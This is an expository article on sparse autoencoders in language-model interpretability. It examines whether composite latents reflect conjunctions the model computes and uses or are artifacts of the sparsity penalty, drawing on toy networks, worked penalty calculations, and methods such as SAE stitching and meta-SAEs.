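# Composite latents in sparse autoencoders: dictionary artifact or conjunction the model uses

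## Composite latents and the two explanations for them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model, to break that activity into pieces a person can interpret. Each piece is a latent, a unit that fires (becomes active) on only a few inputs. Some latents fire on a single concept, such as the colour blue. Others fire only when two or more concepts occur together, for instance on blue squares but not on blue circles or red squares. These are composite latents, and the concepts they join are their parts.

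A composite latent has two possible explanations, and it can look the same under both. It may correspond to a genuine conjunctive feature, in which case the larger network has computed that blue and square coincide, and its later layers depend on that result. Or it may be a dictionary artifact ("dictionary" is the usual word for the full set of latents). In that case, the network holds "blue" and "square" as two separate signals, and the autoencoder has merged them because its training rewards using few latents at a time.

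### Activations and directions

A neural network transforms its input in a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common in this literature is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The $m$ numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and together they form a vector $h$, a point in an $m$-dimensional space.

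In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every token (a word or a piece of one) has a running vector called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLP layers, which are banks of neurons, process each position separately. Both take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) discusses the proposal that the stream works as a communication channel between layers. A signal that one layer adds can stay in the stream until a much later layer uses it, or stay there without any later effect.

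Much interpretability research assumes that a network represents a concept, or "feature", as a direction in activation space. In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, this linear representation hypothesis is

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j .$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\rho_j(x)$ measures how strongly property $j$ is present in it, and $w_j$ is the direction for that property. Under this account, a blue square contributes $w_{\text{blue}} + w_{\text{square}}$ to the activation.

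An $m$-dimensional space has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small ReLU networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which they called superposition. They were unsure how much of this carries over to real networks. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Two ReLU units recover them as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. Recovery fails only when both features are present, because $h$ is then zero, as it is when neither is present. If each feature occurs independently with probability $p$, the failure has probability $p^2$, so this kind of superposition causes very few errors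 when the features are rare.

Overlapping directions are one reason a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and they are the standard motivation for studying units other than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as the latents of sparse autoencoders, which weakens this motivation. Sparse autoencoders are still a central tool for finding directions that nobody has named in advance.

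### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $h$, turns it into a longer vector $z$ of latent activations, and rebuilds $h$ from that:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c .$$

The first equation is the encoder. Row $i$ of the matrix $U$, together with the bias $b_i$, determines when latent $i$ fires and how strongly. The second equation is the decoder. Column $i$ of $D$ is the latent's decoder vector, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ in proportion to its activation $z_i$, and $c$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts all four quantities to minimise, on average over many activations,

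$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, and the second is an L1 sparsity penalty. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between reconstruction error and latent activity. The decoder vectors are fixed at unit length because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the decoder vectors very long. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a direct limit on how many latents can be active. For example, a TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest latent activations on each input and sets the others to zero.

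The researcher chooses the number of latents, which usually far exceeds $m$. One dictionary for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were live. These are counts of the dictionary's latents, not of the model's features. Shi and colleagues call the units "latents" because researchers using the method still have to establish whether the units match anything in the network.

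The encoder has its own bias and nonlinearity, so it can respond to a combination that the network does not represent separately. For example, suppose a latent's encoder adds the blue signal and the square signal, and its bias is large enough to cancel either signal alone but not both together. The latent then fires only on blue squares.

### Colours and shapes

The standard illustration comes from *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), which adapts it from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Objects come in five colours and three shapes, which makes fifteen kinds. A network could give each kind its own neuron, such as one for blue squares and another for blue circles. This "local" code needs fifteen neurons, and only one is active at a time. A compositional code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs only eight neurons, with two active at a time.

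The compositional code is more economical, but the local code permits computations that the compositional code does not. Olah gives the example of a neuron in the next layer that should fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles and white circles. This is easy with the local code, but no weighted sum can do it with the compositional code. The scores of the two wanted objects add up to the combined weights of black, white, circle and triangle, and so do the scores of the two unwanted objects. The two wanted scores therefore cannot both exceed a threshold that neither unwanted score exceeds. Computing conjunctions is useful for a network whose task requires such a distinction.

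Now suppose the network uses the compositional code and a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations. A factored dictionary, with one latent for each part, represents a blue square with two active latents. A composite dictionary, with one latent for each combination, needs only one.

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that the sparsity penalty pushes training towards the composite solution. In his example, two features are common and often occur together, and a third is rare. An autoencoder with three latents may use one for each common feature when it occurs alone and the last for the two together, leaving none for the rare feature. This adds reconstruction error but reduces the sparsity penalty by more. Till suggested that this had already happened in practice. Researchers at Anthropic had found separate latents for the word "the"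 in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing, and he proposed that the model might represent only the word and the subject matter, each separately.

A month later, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They trained a tiny network to compress two pairs of features, modelled on colours and shapes, into two dimensions, and then trained autoencoders on its activations. The autoencoders mostly learned the combinations, and some did so even when three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature. But the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. A commenter pointed out that the activations in the two main datasets varied most along the diagonals between the features, which made the combinations the natural axes of the data. Anders conceded that in the first dataset the autoencoder "isn't really learning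 'composed features.'"

Researchers sometimes cite Wattenberg and Viégas for the same argument, but their paper describes a different mechanism, which points to the opposite explanation. They consider networks that bind two concepts by an operation resembling multiplication, which gives every pair of concepts its own direction. With $m$ basic features, the activations can then contain up to $m^2$ pair directions, and an autoencoder that finds some of them has found structure the network created. They speculate that this explains latents much like the ones Till used that same year as evidence for the other explanation. One of their examples is a latent for prepositions in scientific contexts and another is a latent for prepositions in discussions of poetry, in a model where no latent for English prepositions in general had been found.

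The most recent theoretical work gives some reason to expect fewer artifacts in large dictionaries. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) imagine someone whose window always shows a tree beside a sidewalk and who coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until a tree appears alone and the speaker has to say something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Two separate words would then have been better. They prove that under suitable conditions, larger autoencoders recover more and more of the basic features, starting with the most common. These conditions include a well-chosen level of sparsity and parts that also occur separately. Parts that always occur together remain inseparable. The theory also assumes that activations are sums of some fixed set of directions, which could include a direction the network computed for a conjunction. A composite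 latent that survives in a very large dictionary could therefore represent a conjunction the network computes, or its parts could simply never have occurred separately in the data.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), of Apollo Research, gave the clearest general statement of the disagreement. They distinguish features of the activations, which help explain the statistical structure of the activation vectors, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. The two can differ because activations inherit regularities from the data. If a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, its activations will reflect the curve even if every computation in the network treats the two numbers as unrelated.

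They offer a way to make each notion precise. To find features of the activations, one looks for the decomposition that describes the activations in the fewest bits. To find features of the model, one draws the whole network as a causal graph, with a node for each feature and an edge wherever an earlier feature helps to compute a later one, and looks for the decomposition that gives the fewest edges.

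The two criteria favour different dictionaries for colours and shapes if later layers use colour and shape independently, with one component for each colour and one for each shape. The composite dictionary does better on the first criterion because it describes each object with a single active latent. In the causal graph, though, each of its fifteen latents needs an edge to a colour component and another to a shape component, thirty in total, whereas the factored dictionary needs eight. The comparison changes if the network contains a component that responds only to blue squares and takes its input from a direction that exists only for them. A "blue square" node then accounts for that component with one edge. Which dictionary is better depends on what the later layers do, so it can't be determined from the activations of one layer alone.

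The difference matters to anyone who acts on a latent. Chughtai and Bushnaq mention monitoring, where a person watches a model's internal state for signs of some condition. If a composite latent is an artifact, later layers respond to its parts wherever they occur, so a monitor built on the latent will miss the many inputs where the parts occur but the latent is inactive. Someone who suppresses such a latent to remove a behaviour will also subtract some "blue" and some "square". But a researcher who treats every composite latent as a sum of parts will overlook conjunctions the model does depend on.

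### Computed and used

"Genuine" covers two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether the network computes the conjunction. Let $a$ be 1 if the input contains blue and 0 if not, let $b$ do the same for square, and write the activation as

$$h = a\,w_{\text{blue}} + b\,w_{\text{square}} + ab\,w_{\text{both}} .$$

The last term is present only when both parts are present. If the network just adds up its parts, $w_{\text{both}}$ is zero. A single neuron can make it nonzero. For example, $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ equals 1 for a blue square and 0 for everything else.

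The second question is whether any later neuron, attention head or output would behave differently if $ab\,w_{\text{both}}$ were removed and the other two terms were left alone. From here on, something counts as a genuine conjunctive feature only if the answer to both questions is yes.

A network can compute a conjunction and never use it. Shi and colleagues call this the existence-versus-use gap and illustrate it with a theorem by Hänni and colleagues (2024) about one-layer networks with random weights. If few inputs are active at once, every pairwise conjunction of the inputs can be read approximately from such a network's activations, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$. The network was not trained to compute these conjunctions and has no later layers to use them. In a trained model, some conjunctions may likewise be by-products of neurons that serve another purpose.

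A model's behaviour can also depend on a conjunction that the layer under study doesn't represent. For example, the layer may represent "blue" and "square" only separately, while a neuron in a later layer combines them and makes the model respond to blue squares in a special way. An autoencoder trained on the earlier layer might still learn a "blue square" latent, and the model's special response would seem to confirm that this layer represents the conjunction.

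Even once both questions are answered, whether a composite latent counts as a mistake depends on the standard used to judge it. Shi and colleagues note that networks themselves sometimes merge correlated concepts. A dictionary that merges the same concepts describes the network correctly, even though it doesn't match a human list of concepts.

### Probes and patching

The linear probe, a simple classifier, is one of two basic techniques that recur in attempts to answer these questions. The researcher labels activations by whether some property was present, then fits a weighted sum of their coordinates to predict the label. A successful probe shows that the property is accessible from the activations, but not that the network has a separate feature for it. Olah observes that a probe for "red" would succeed on the local code, where no neuron stands for red, by adding up the neurons for all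 the red objects. Conversely, on the compositional code, which has neurons only for individual properties, a probe can pick out blue squares perfectly by adding the blue and square neurons and setting its threshold between one and two.

Activation patching tests whether a network's later computation depends on a given internal activation. The researcher runs the network on an input, replaces or edits that activation, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures how the output changes. For example, one might run the network on a red square and swap in the colour signal from a run on a blue square. If the output changes to the one for blue squares, later computation depends on the part of the activation that changed.

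Editing a composite latent also edits its parts, so it is hard to tell which part caused a change in the output. Shi and colleagues review an example from an experiment by Chanin and colleagues. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, one latent fired on the word "short", and its decoder vector also contained some of the direction for "begins with S". Chanin and colleagues switched the latent off while the model was identifying the word's first letter. The model's score for the right letter, relative to the average wrong one, fell by more than 6 units, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. When they first removed the "begins with S" direction from the latent, switching it off no longer had that effect. The output had depended on the "begins with S" part of the latent, which the label "short" does not describe.

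## How a dictionary produces a conjunction that the network never computed

An autoencoder can add a conjunction that is absent from the activations it reconstructs, and two concepts are enough to show how. As before, $a$ and $b$ are 1 or 0 depending on whether the input contains blue and square. The network writes blue along a direction $u$ and square along a direction $v$, so its activation is

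$$x = a\,u + b\,v .$$

Suppose $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Then $u \cdot x = a$ and $v \cdot x = b$. The network has represented the two signals separately, without computing their conjunction.

### An exact dictionary with one active latent

Now give the autoencoder three latents:

$$z_{\text{blue only}} = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot x - v \cdot x)$$

$$z_{\text{square only}} = \text{ReLU}(v \cdot x - u \cdot x)$$

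$$z_{\text{composite}} = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot x + v \cdot x - 1)$$

Their decoder vectors are $u$, $v$ and $u + v$. There are only four possible inputs to check.

| Input | $x$ | Blue only | Square only | Composite | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0$ |
| Blue | $u$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | $u$ |
| Square | $v$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | $v$ |
| Blue square | $u + v$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | $u + v$ |

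Every reconstruction is exact, and no input activates more than one latent. A factored dictionary with the latents $\text{ReLU}(u \cdot x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(v \cdot x)$ is also exact, but a blue square activates both of its latents. The AND comes entirely from the composite latent's bias and nonlinearity.

The L1 penalty depends on the size of the activations, so the reduction in penalty must be calculated with decoder vectors of unit length. The composite latent then writes along $(u + v)/\sqrt{2}$ and needs an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ to reproduce a blue square. The two latents of the factored dictionary need activations of 1 each, for a total of 2. The composite dictionary therefore lowers the penalty on every blue square by about $0.59\lambda$ with no loss of accuracy. It has one more latent, but the objective does not penalise dictionary size.

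A TopK autoencoder can produce the same AND without a bias. Suppose it keeps only the highest-scoring latent, and each latent's score is the projection of $x$ onto its unit-length decoder vector. On an input with blue alone, the blue latent scores 1 and the composite latent scores 0.71, so the autoencoder sets the composite latent to zero. On a blue square, the composite latent scores 1.41 and the blue and square latents score 1 each, so the autoencoder keeps only the composite latent.

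*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for which conjunctions a single latent in a ReLU autoencoder can produce in this way. The paper treats a concept as a set of activation vectors. For a finite set of inputs, some ReLU latent fires on every member of the concept and on nothing else exactly when the convex hull of the members, the smallest convex region that contains them, shares no points with the convex hull of the non-members.

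In the example, the four inputs are the corners of a square. The three corners other than $u + v$ form a triangle that does not contain $u + v$, so a single threshold can separate the blue squares from the other inputs. A ReLU latent can detect a conjunction of any number $k$ of on-off parts with perpendicular directions in the same way, by adding the $k$ projections and subtracting $k - 1$. But no ReLU latent can pick out "blue or square but not both", because the line from $u$ to $v$ crosses the line from $0$ to $u + v$. A ReLU latent that fired on exactly those inputs would show that the activations contain something beyond $a\,u + b\,v$, but one that fires on a plain AND does not show this.

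The theorem is about which encoders exist, but training may not find them. In autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues found no single latent for tokens that begin with a space and a capital letter. The closest match was the set of tokens on which two latents fired together. More generally, the inputs shared by two latents rarely matched the firing pattern of any latent in the dictionary. Real dictionaries contain composite latents for only a minority of combinations.

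### Four test networks

The example doesn't specify whether $x$ also contains a conjunction signal or what the network does with $x$. Let $w$ be a third unit vector, perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$. Combining the two possibilities for the activation, with and without a conjunction signal, with the two for the later computation gives four test networks.

| Network | Activation $x$ | Output | Output for neither, blue, square, blue square |
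|---|---|---|---|
| Separate-parts | $a\,u + b\,v$ | $u \cdot x + v \cdot x$ | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| Later-conjunction | $a\,u + b\,v$ | $\text{ReLU}(u \cdot x + v \cdot x - 1)$ | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Unused-conjunction | $a\,u + b\,v + ab\,w$ | $u \cdot x + v \cdot x$ | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| Used-conjunction | $a\,u + b\,v + ab\,w$ | $w \cdot x$ | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The separate-parts network combines blue and square only by adding them. The later-conjunction network computes the AND, but only after the layer under study, which holds just the parts. In the unused-conjunction network, an earlier neuron has already computed the AND and written it along $w$, but no later computation uses it. Only the used-conjunction network has a genuine conjunctive feature at this layer, because its output depends on $w$ alone.

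Since $w$ is perpendicular to $u$ and $v$, the projections $u \cdot x$ and $v \cdot x$ still equal $a$ and $b$ in all four networks. The composite latent's encoder therefore computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ in each one, and the latent fires only on blue squares, with the same strength. Researchers usually interpret a latent by collecting the inputs on which it fires most strongly, but here they would collect the same blue squares from each network, however many inputs they gathered. Comparing outputs would not distinguish the later-conjunction network from the used-conjunction network either, because their outputs are identical on every input.

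The decoder vector does differ. Exact reconstruction requires $u + v$ in the first two rows of the table and $u + v + w$ in the last two. A separate latent for $w$ would make this difference obvious, but an optimal dictionary under an L1 penalty cannot contain one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that every such dictionary must satisfy, which imply that no latent fires only while another latent is firing. A latent for $w$ would fire only alongside the latents for blue and square.

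On a blue square, three latents along $u$, $v$ and $w$ have a total activation of 3, while one latent along $u + v + w$ has an activation of only $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. The penalty favors the single latent, so even when the network has computed a conjunction, the autoencoder tends to bundle that signal with the parts. The resulting latent fires on exactly the same inputs as one that bundles the parts alone.

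### What one layer leaves undetermined

The separate-parts and later-conjunction networks have the same activation $x$ on every input, so any method that examines only $x$ must give the same answer for both. The same is true of the unused-conjunction and used-conjunction networks. This is the smallest case of a general claim by Chughtai and Bushnaq of Apollo Research, that one layer's activations are not enough to determine which features the model uses.

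The researchers doubt that a different sparsity penalty would stop an autoencoder with four latents from learning the four combinations of two colours and two shapes. One could design the method to favour separate colours and shapes, but that assumes the answer. In a real network, one would also have to know where to look for this two-by-two structure among an unknown number of other latents.

Autoencoders need not always merge parts. In reply to a comment, Apollo Research gave a counterexample with two groups of nine features, where an average of three features in each group are active at a time. A dictionary with one latent for each cross-group pair has 81 latents, nine of them active. A factored dictionary, with one latent per feature, has 18 latents, six of them active, so a well-tuned autoencoder should learn the factored dictionary.

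In general, if $s$ features are active in one group and $t$ in the other, the pair dictionary uses $st$ active latents and the factored dictionary uses $s + t$. The pair dictionary is sparser only when $s$ or $t$ is 1. Colours and shapes meet that condition because each object has one colour and one shape.

Yet the sparser dictionary in the counterexample could be wrong. The network might compute with all 81 pairs because its later layers need them. Optimizing for sparsity can therefore make an autoencoder split conjunctions that the network uses, as well as create ones that it never computed.

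One commenter objected that the factors should be visible without looking at later layers. If every activation is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, and colour and shape lie in separate subspaces, a researcher can in principle notice this and choose the factored dictionary. Apollo Research agreed that the structure might be noticeable, but said its presence in the activations does not show that the model uses it.

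The objection is right that activations can reveal whether the layer contains a conjunction signal. The activations of the separate-parts and unused-conjunction test networks differ, and a comparison called the interaction contrast can detect the extra term $ab\,w$. But a clean sum of parts doesn't distinguish the separate-parts network from the later-conjunction network, and even if a researcher finds the extra term, they can't tell whether later layers use it.

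Another commenter thought the choice of dictionary mattered less than the post suggested. In a space of colours and shapes, the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later layers should together give the effect of "red", so a composite dictionary would lose nothing. This works if the later layers add the parts. In the separate-parts network the output is

$$z_{\text{blue only}} + z_{\text{square only}} + 2\,z_{\text{composite}},$$

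and the composite latent contributes exactly what blue and square contribute alone. In the later-conjunction network the output is $z_{\text{composite}}$, and "blue" has no fixed effect, because its effect depends on whether the object is square. To find out which case applies, one has to look at the later layers. Apollo Research had made a similar point to the same commenter: a network's individual neurons also contain everything it represents, and finding its features by studying later computation is the work that a decomposition was supposed to do.

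Even so, it could be useful to decompose one layer at a time first, then use later layers to correct the result. The commenter who raised the first objection suggested this, and the respondent agreed that the argument does not rule it out. Methods that train on more than one layer, such as transcoders and crosscoders, add some of the missing information, but their basic versions have the same problem.

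### A toy experiment with a disputed ground truth

Anders, Neo and colleagues ran into this problem by accident in a toy experiment. Each input in their two main datasets contained one feature from the pair $x_1, x_2$ and one from the pair $y_1, y_2$. The trained network put $x_1$ and $x_2$ at opposite ends of one axis of its two-dimensional activation space, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ at opposite ends of the other. The activations lay on the diagonals when the two active features always had equal strength, and filled a square when the strengths varied independently. The researchers were surprised that the autoencoders learned the combinations, which correspond to diagonal decoder vectors, more cleanly when the strengths were independent.

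One commenter questioned whether the diagonals were a mistake, arguing that the experimenters had chosen the axes and that the autoencoder's training data contained no trace of that choice. The commenter who had called the diagonals the natural axes of the data also calculated the sparsity penalty. For two features of equal strength $A$, latents along the axes have a total activation of $2A$, while a single latent along the diagonal needs only $\sqrt{2}A$.

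The four combinations were equally common, so the data varied equally in every direction, not most along the diagonals. The penalty calculation does not depend on that, and it extends to independent strengths $A$ and $B$. Axis-aligned latents then have a total activation of $A + B$, while diagonal latents have $\sqrt{2}\max(A, B)$. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, these totals average 1 and about 0.94, so the diagonal latents still have a slightly lower penalty.

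The claim that the data contained no trace of the original axes is also slightly too strong. With independent strengths, the two original coordinates are statistically independent and the two diagonal ones are not, so a method based on statistical independence could have recovered the axes. The experimenters also trained the toy network's output layer to reproduce $x_1$, $x_2$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ separately, so their choice of features became part of the network through its training target. An autoencoder trained only on the hidden activations had no access to that output layer.

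In the dataset with many single-feature inputs, the activations themselves gave better grounds for treating the axes as the ground truth, because those inputs lay on the axes. The autoencoders found the axes more often in this dataset, but no learning rate or penalty strength made them do so reliably. Poor training may explain some of these failures. Till noted that few runs came close to the exact diagonals even in the equal-strength dataset, where they were optimal.

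### When training merges parts

Dorrell's 2026 theory explains more clearly which conditions favour merging. It applies to an L1-trained dictionary with as many latents as it can use. Whenever two latents jointly reconstruct an activation, a single latent pointing at that activation can reconstruct it with less total activity. The dictionary with the least total activity therefore has one latent for each ray, meaning each distinct direction from the decoder's constant offset in which data lie.

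With a very weak penalty, the best offset is the point with the smallest average distance to the data. If more than half of the inputs contain neither blue nor square, that point is the origin. Three rays then reach the other inputs, corresponding to the three latents in the opening example. If all four combinations are equally common, the best offset is the centre of their four points, with one ray for each combination.

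Peng and colleagues prove a result that seems to suggest the opposite. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most $K$ basic features, and that for every combination of $K$ features, the strengths vary freely. Under technical conditions on the dictionaries, every exact dictionary needs at least $K$ active latents, and any exact dictionary with fewer latents in total must use at least $2K$ of them on some input.

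This theorem does not apply to the opening example because the example's parts are either on or off. All blue squares lie at the single point $u + v$, which one latent can reproduce. If blue and square varied in strength independently, the blue squares would fill a patch of the plane, and no finite set of latents could reproduce the whole patch with only one latent active at a time. Uniqueness results like this also depend on how the dictionary's directions overlap, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is poorly understood whether trained autoencoders meet such conditions.

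Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the form of the sparsity constraint. Merging "blue" and "square" into one latent lowers an L1 penalty on every blue square. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents, and their theory sets the limit at $K$, the number of features in an input. An autoencoder that may use two latents gains nothing from merging two features. If it could use only one, it would have to merge them or leave one out.

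Their experiments suggest that the limit matters in practice. They trained TopK autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. As the dictionary grew, the best latent for the prefix "a" at first became less accurate, because it stopped firing on many words with narrower prefixes such as "ab" and "ap". Its accuracy recovered in still larger dictionaries. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller autoencoders use as many active latents as the largest ones, so it was probably caused by a limit that was too strict.

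Other measurements fit this explanation. In an L1-trained autoencoder for GPT-2 small, Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text used in training and found none that violated the optimality condition. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs, such as "Jazz" and "John Coltrane", in their largest TopK dictionary for a Gemini embedding model. These results come from different models, so the training method may not be the only cause of the difference. But Zhang and colleagues saw a similar change within a single model, Gemma-2-2B. As the average number of active latents rose across its autoencoders, the probability that a broad latent fired along with a narrower one under it rose from 0.41 to 0.91, then to 0.99. Whether a "blue" latent stays active on blue squares can therefore depend on a setting the researcher chose.

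In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) measured how often latents behave as separate parts by comparing the set of latents active on a combined input with the union of those active on each part alone. For blue and square, the two sets match perfectly in a factored dictionary. They don't overlap in the three-latent dictionary from the opening example, because the blue square activates only the composite latent.

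The first test used artificial activations in 50 dimensions, built from up to 100 features that each occurred independently on 20% of inputs. The autoencoders had an L1 penalty, yet the match was mostly between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is perfect. In a version with 1,000 dimensions, the match was poor when there were far fewer latents than features, and it generally rose sharply once the numbers were comparable.

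These conditions favour composite latents much less than the case of colours and shapes does. The 500 features form 124,750 pairs, while the largest dictionary had 10,000 latents. An average input contained about 100 features, and no pair was more common than any other. The experiment shows that an L1 penalty need not produce composites when parts combine freely, but it does not test parts that come in a few common combinations.

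Real language models gave a very different result. Bolik and colleagues put nouns into a fixed sentence, added up to five adjectives one at a time, and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's original latents, and more adjectives switched off more of them. The pattern was broadly similar across models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. If latents stood for separate parts, "yellow shovel" would keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow".

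Composite latents could account for some of this loss if, for example, a latent for yellow shovels replaces one for shovels, but the measure counts only the latents that switch off, not their replacements. TopK autoencoders also limit how many latents can be active, so once that limit is reached, each new latent displaces another. Bolik and colleagues doubt that the loss comes mainly from narrower latents taking over from broader ones, because autoencoders designed to reduce that effect showed the same trends. They also think interference between overlapping directions is not enough to explain the size of the loss. The model itself may cause part of it, since attention heads can carry information about the adjective to the noun's position and change the activation there before the autoencoder encodes it.

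## Testing whether the decoder vector is a sum of its parts

In the four test networks, the composite latent's decoder vector points along $u + v$ if the layer holds only the parts, and along $u + v + w$ if it also holds a conjunction signal. A researcher who knows the directions for "blue" and "square" can therefore measure how much of the decoder vector those directions account for.

The test starts with a set of candidate part directions $p_1, \dots, p_n$. The researcher then looks for the combination of a few of them that comes closest to the decoder vector $d$,

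$$\hat{d} = \sum_j c_j\, p_j \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero coefficients},$$

and reports the share of squared length that this combination explains,

$$R = 1 - \frac{\lVert d - \hat{d} \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2},$$

along with the remainder $d - \hat{d}$. The limit $k$ is essential. In a space with 768 dimensions, any 768 linearly independent directions can reproduce every vector exactly, whatever they represent.

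The test gives the following results with $u$ and $v$ as the candidates. In the last row, blue squares in the data also tend to be large, and $t$ is the direction for "large".

| Decoder vector points along | Share explained by $u$ and $v$ | Remainder points along |
|---|---|---|
| $u + v$ | 100% | no remainder |
| $u + v + w$ | 67% | $w$ |
| $u + v + 0.5\,w$ | 89% | $w$ |
| $u + v + t$ | 67% | $t$ |

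For a conjunction signal of strength $\gamma$, the explained share is $2/(2 + \gamma^2)$. If the signal is one tenth as strong as each part, this share is 99.5%, but a later neuron with a large weight on $w$ could still depend on the signal.

Even a share of 100% doesn't rule out a conjunction signal, because the network could write the signal along $u + v$ instead of along a new direction. The activation for a blue square would then be longer than the sum of its parts but point the same way. Since decoder vectors have unit length, the extra length would appear in how strongly the latent fires, which the test doesn't measure.

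The test also cannot distinguish the separate-parts network from the later-conjunction network, since the two have identical activations. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out more generally that existing work on the structure of latents, including work on polynomial decoders, does not establish how the latents' contributions combine in the rest of the model.

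### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

In a real network, nobody knows the part directions in advance. A smaller autoencoder trained on the same activations is one place to look for them, since its latents tend to be more general. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAE stitching, a method to test whether the latents of a larger autoencoder contain new information or repackage what a smaller one already has. The paper used eight autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

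The basic operation is to add a latent from the larger autoencoder to the smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information the smaller autoencoder was missing. If it rises, the reconstruction probably contains the same information twice.

Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, to sort latents into two groups. They called a latent "novel" if its decoder vector had a similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller autoencoder, and a "reconstruction latent" otherwise. For Gemma they set the threshold at 0.4. They chose both values through exploratory analysis.

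The researchers could add novel latents directly to the smaller dictionary, but reconstruction latents had to replace their counterparts. To do this, they linked every pair of latents above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole. They alternated the two operations to move in steps from the 768-latent autoencoder to one with 12,288 latents.

The novel latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete. Adding all the novel latents from the 1,536-latent autoencoder to the 768-latent one reduced the smaller autoencoder's error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. The main results show that they also reduced the error on average, but an appendix reports that they generally increased it.

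Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller autoencoder, as composites of those latents would. But the result depends heavily on the similarity threshold. The decoder vector $(u + v)/\sqrt{2}$ has a similarity of 0.71 with each of its parts, just enough to count as a reconstruction latent for GPT-2. Adding a conjunction signal $w$ gives $(u + v + w)/\sqrt{3}$, which lowers the similarity to 0.58, so the latent counts as novel. A plain sum of three parts also has a similarity of 0.58 with each part, so this drop doesn't distinguish a conjunction signal from a third part. At the lower Gemma threshold, all three would be reconstruction latents.

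Measuring the error directly doesn't solve the problem. On a blue square in the used-conjunction network, a factored dictionary reconstructs $u + v$ and misses $w$, which gives a squared error of 1. Adding the composite latent supplies $w$ but also adds $u$ and $v$ a second time, so the error rises to 2. The error would fall only if the conjunction signal were more than $\sqrt{2}$ times as strong as each part. To see that the composite latent contains something new, one has to replace both part latents with it at once.

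### Meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues also looked for parts using a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder vectors of another sparse autoencoder. Its latents, called meta-latents, are directions that many decoder vectors share. For example, a composite dictionary for five colours and three shapes has fifteen decoder vectors, one for each combination of colour and shape. A meta-SAE with eight meta-latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, can reconstruct each decoder vector by activating two of them.

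If the network also writes a different conjunction signal for each of the fifteen combinations, the colours and shapes are still the only directions that several decoder vectors share. A small meta-SAE will therefore tend to learn them and leave the conjunction signals in its reconstruction error. The researcher gets the same interpretable list of parts whether or not the network computed the conjunctions, and only the share of the decoder vectors left unexplained differs.

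The GPT-2 meta-SAE was trained on 49,152 decoder vectors and explained 55.47% of their variance. It had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each vector. Variance explained is the same kind of measure as $R$, but calculated over the whole set and relative to the average vector. The unexplained 45% is more than the third left unexplained in the test networks with a conjunction signal, although an average can hide large differences between latents.

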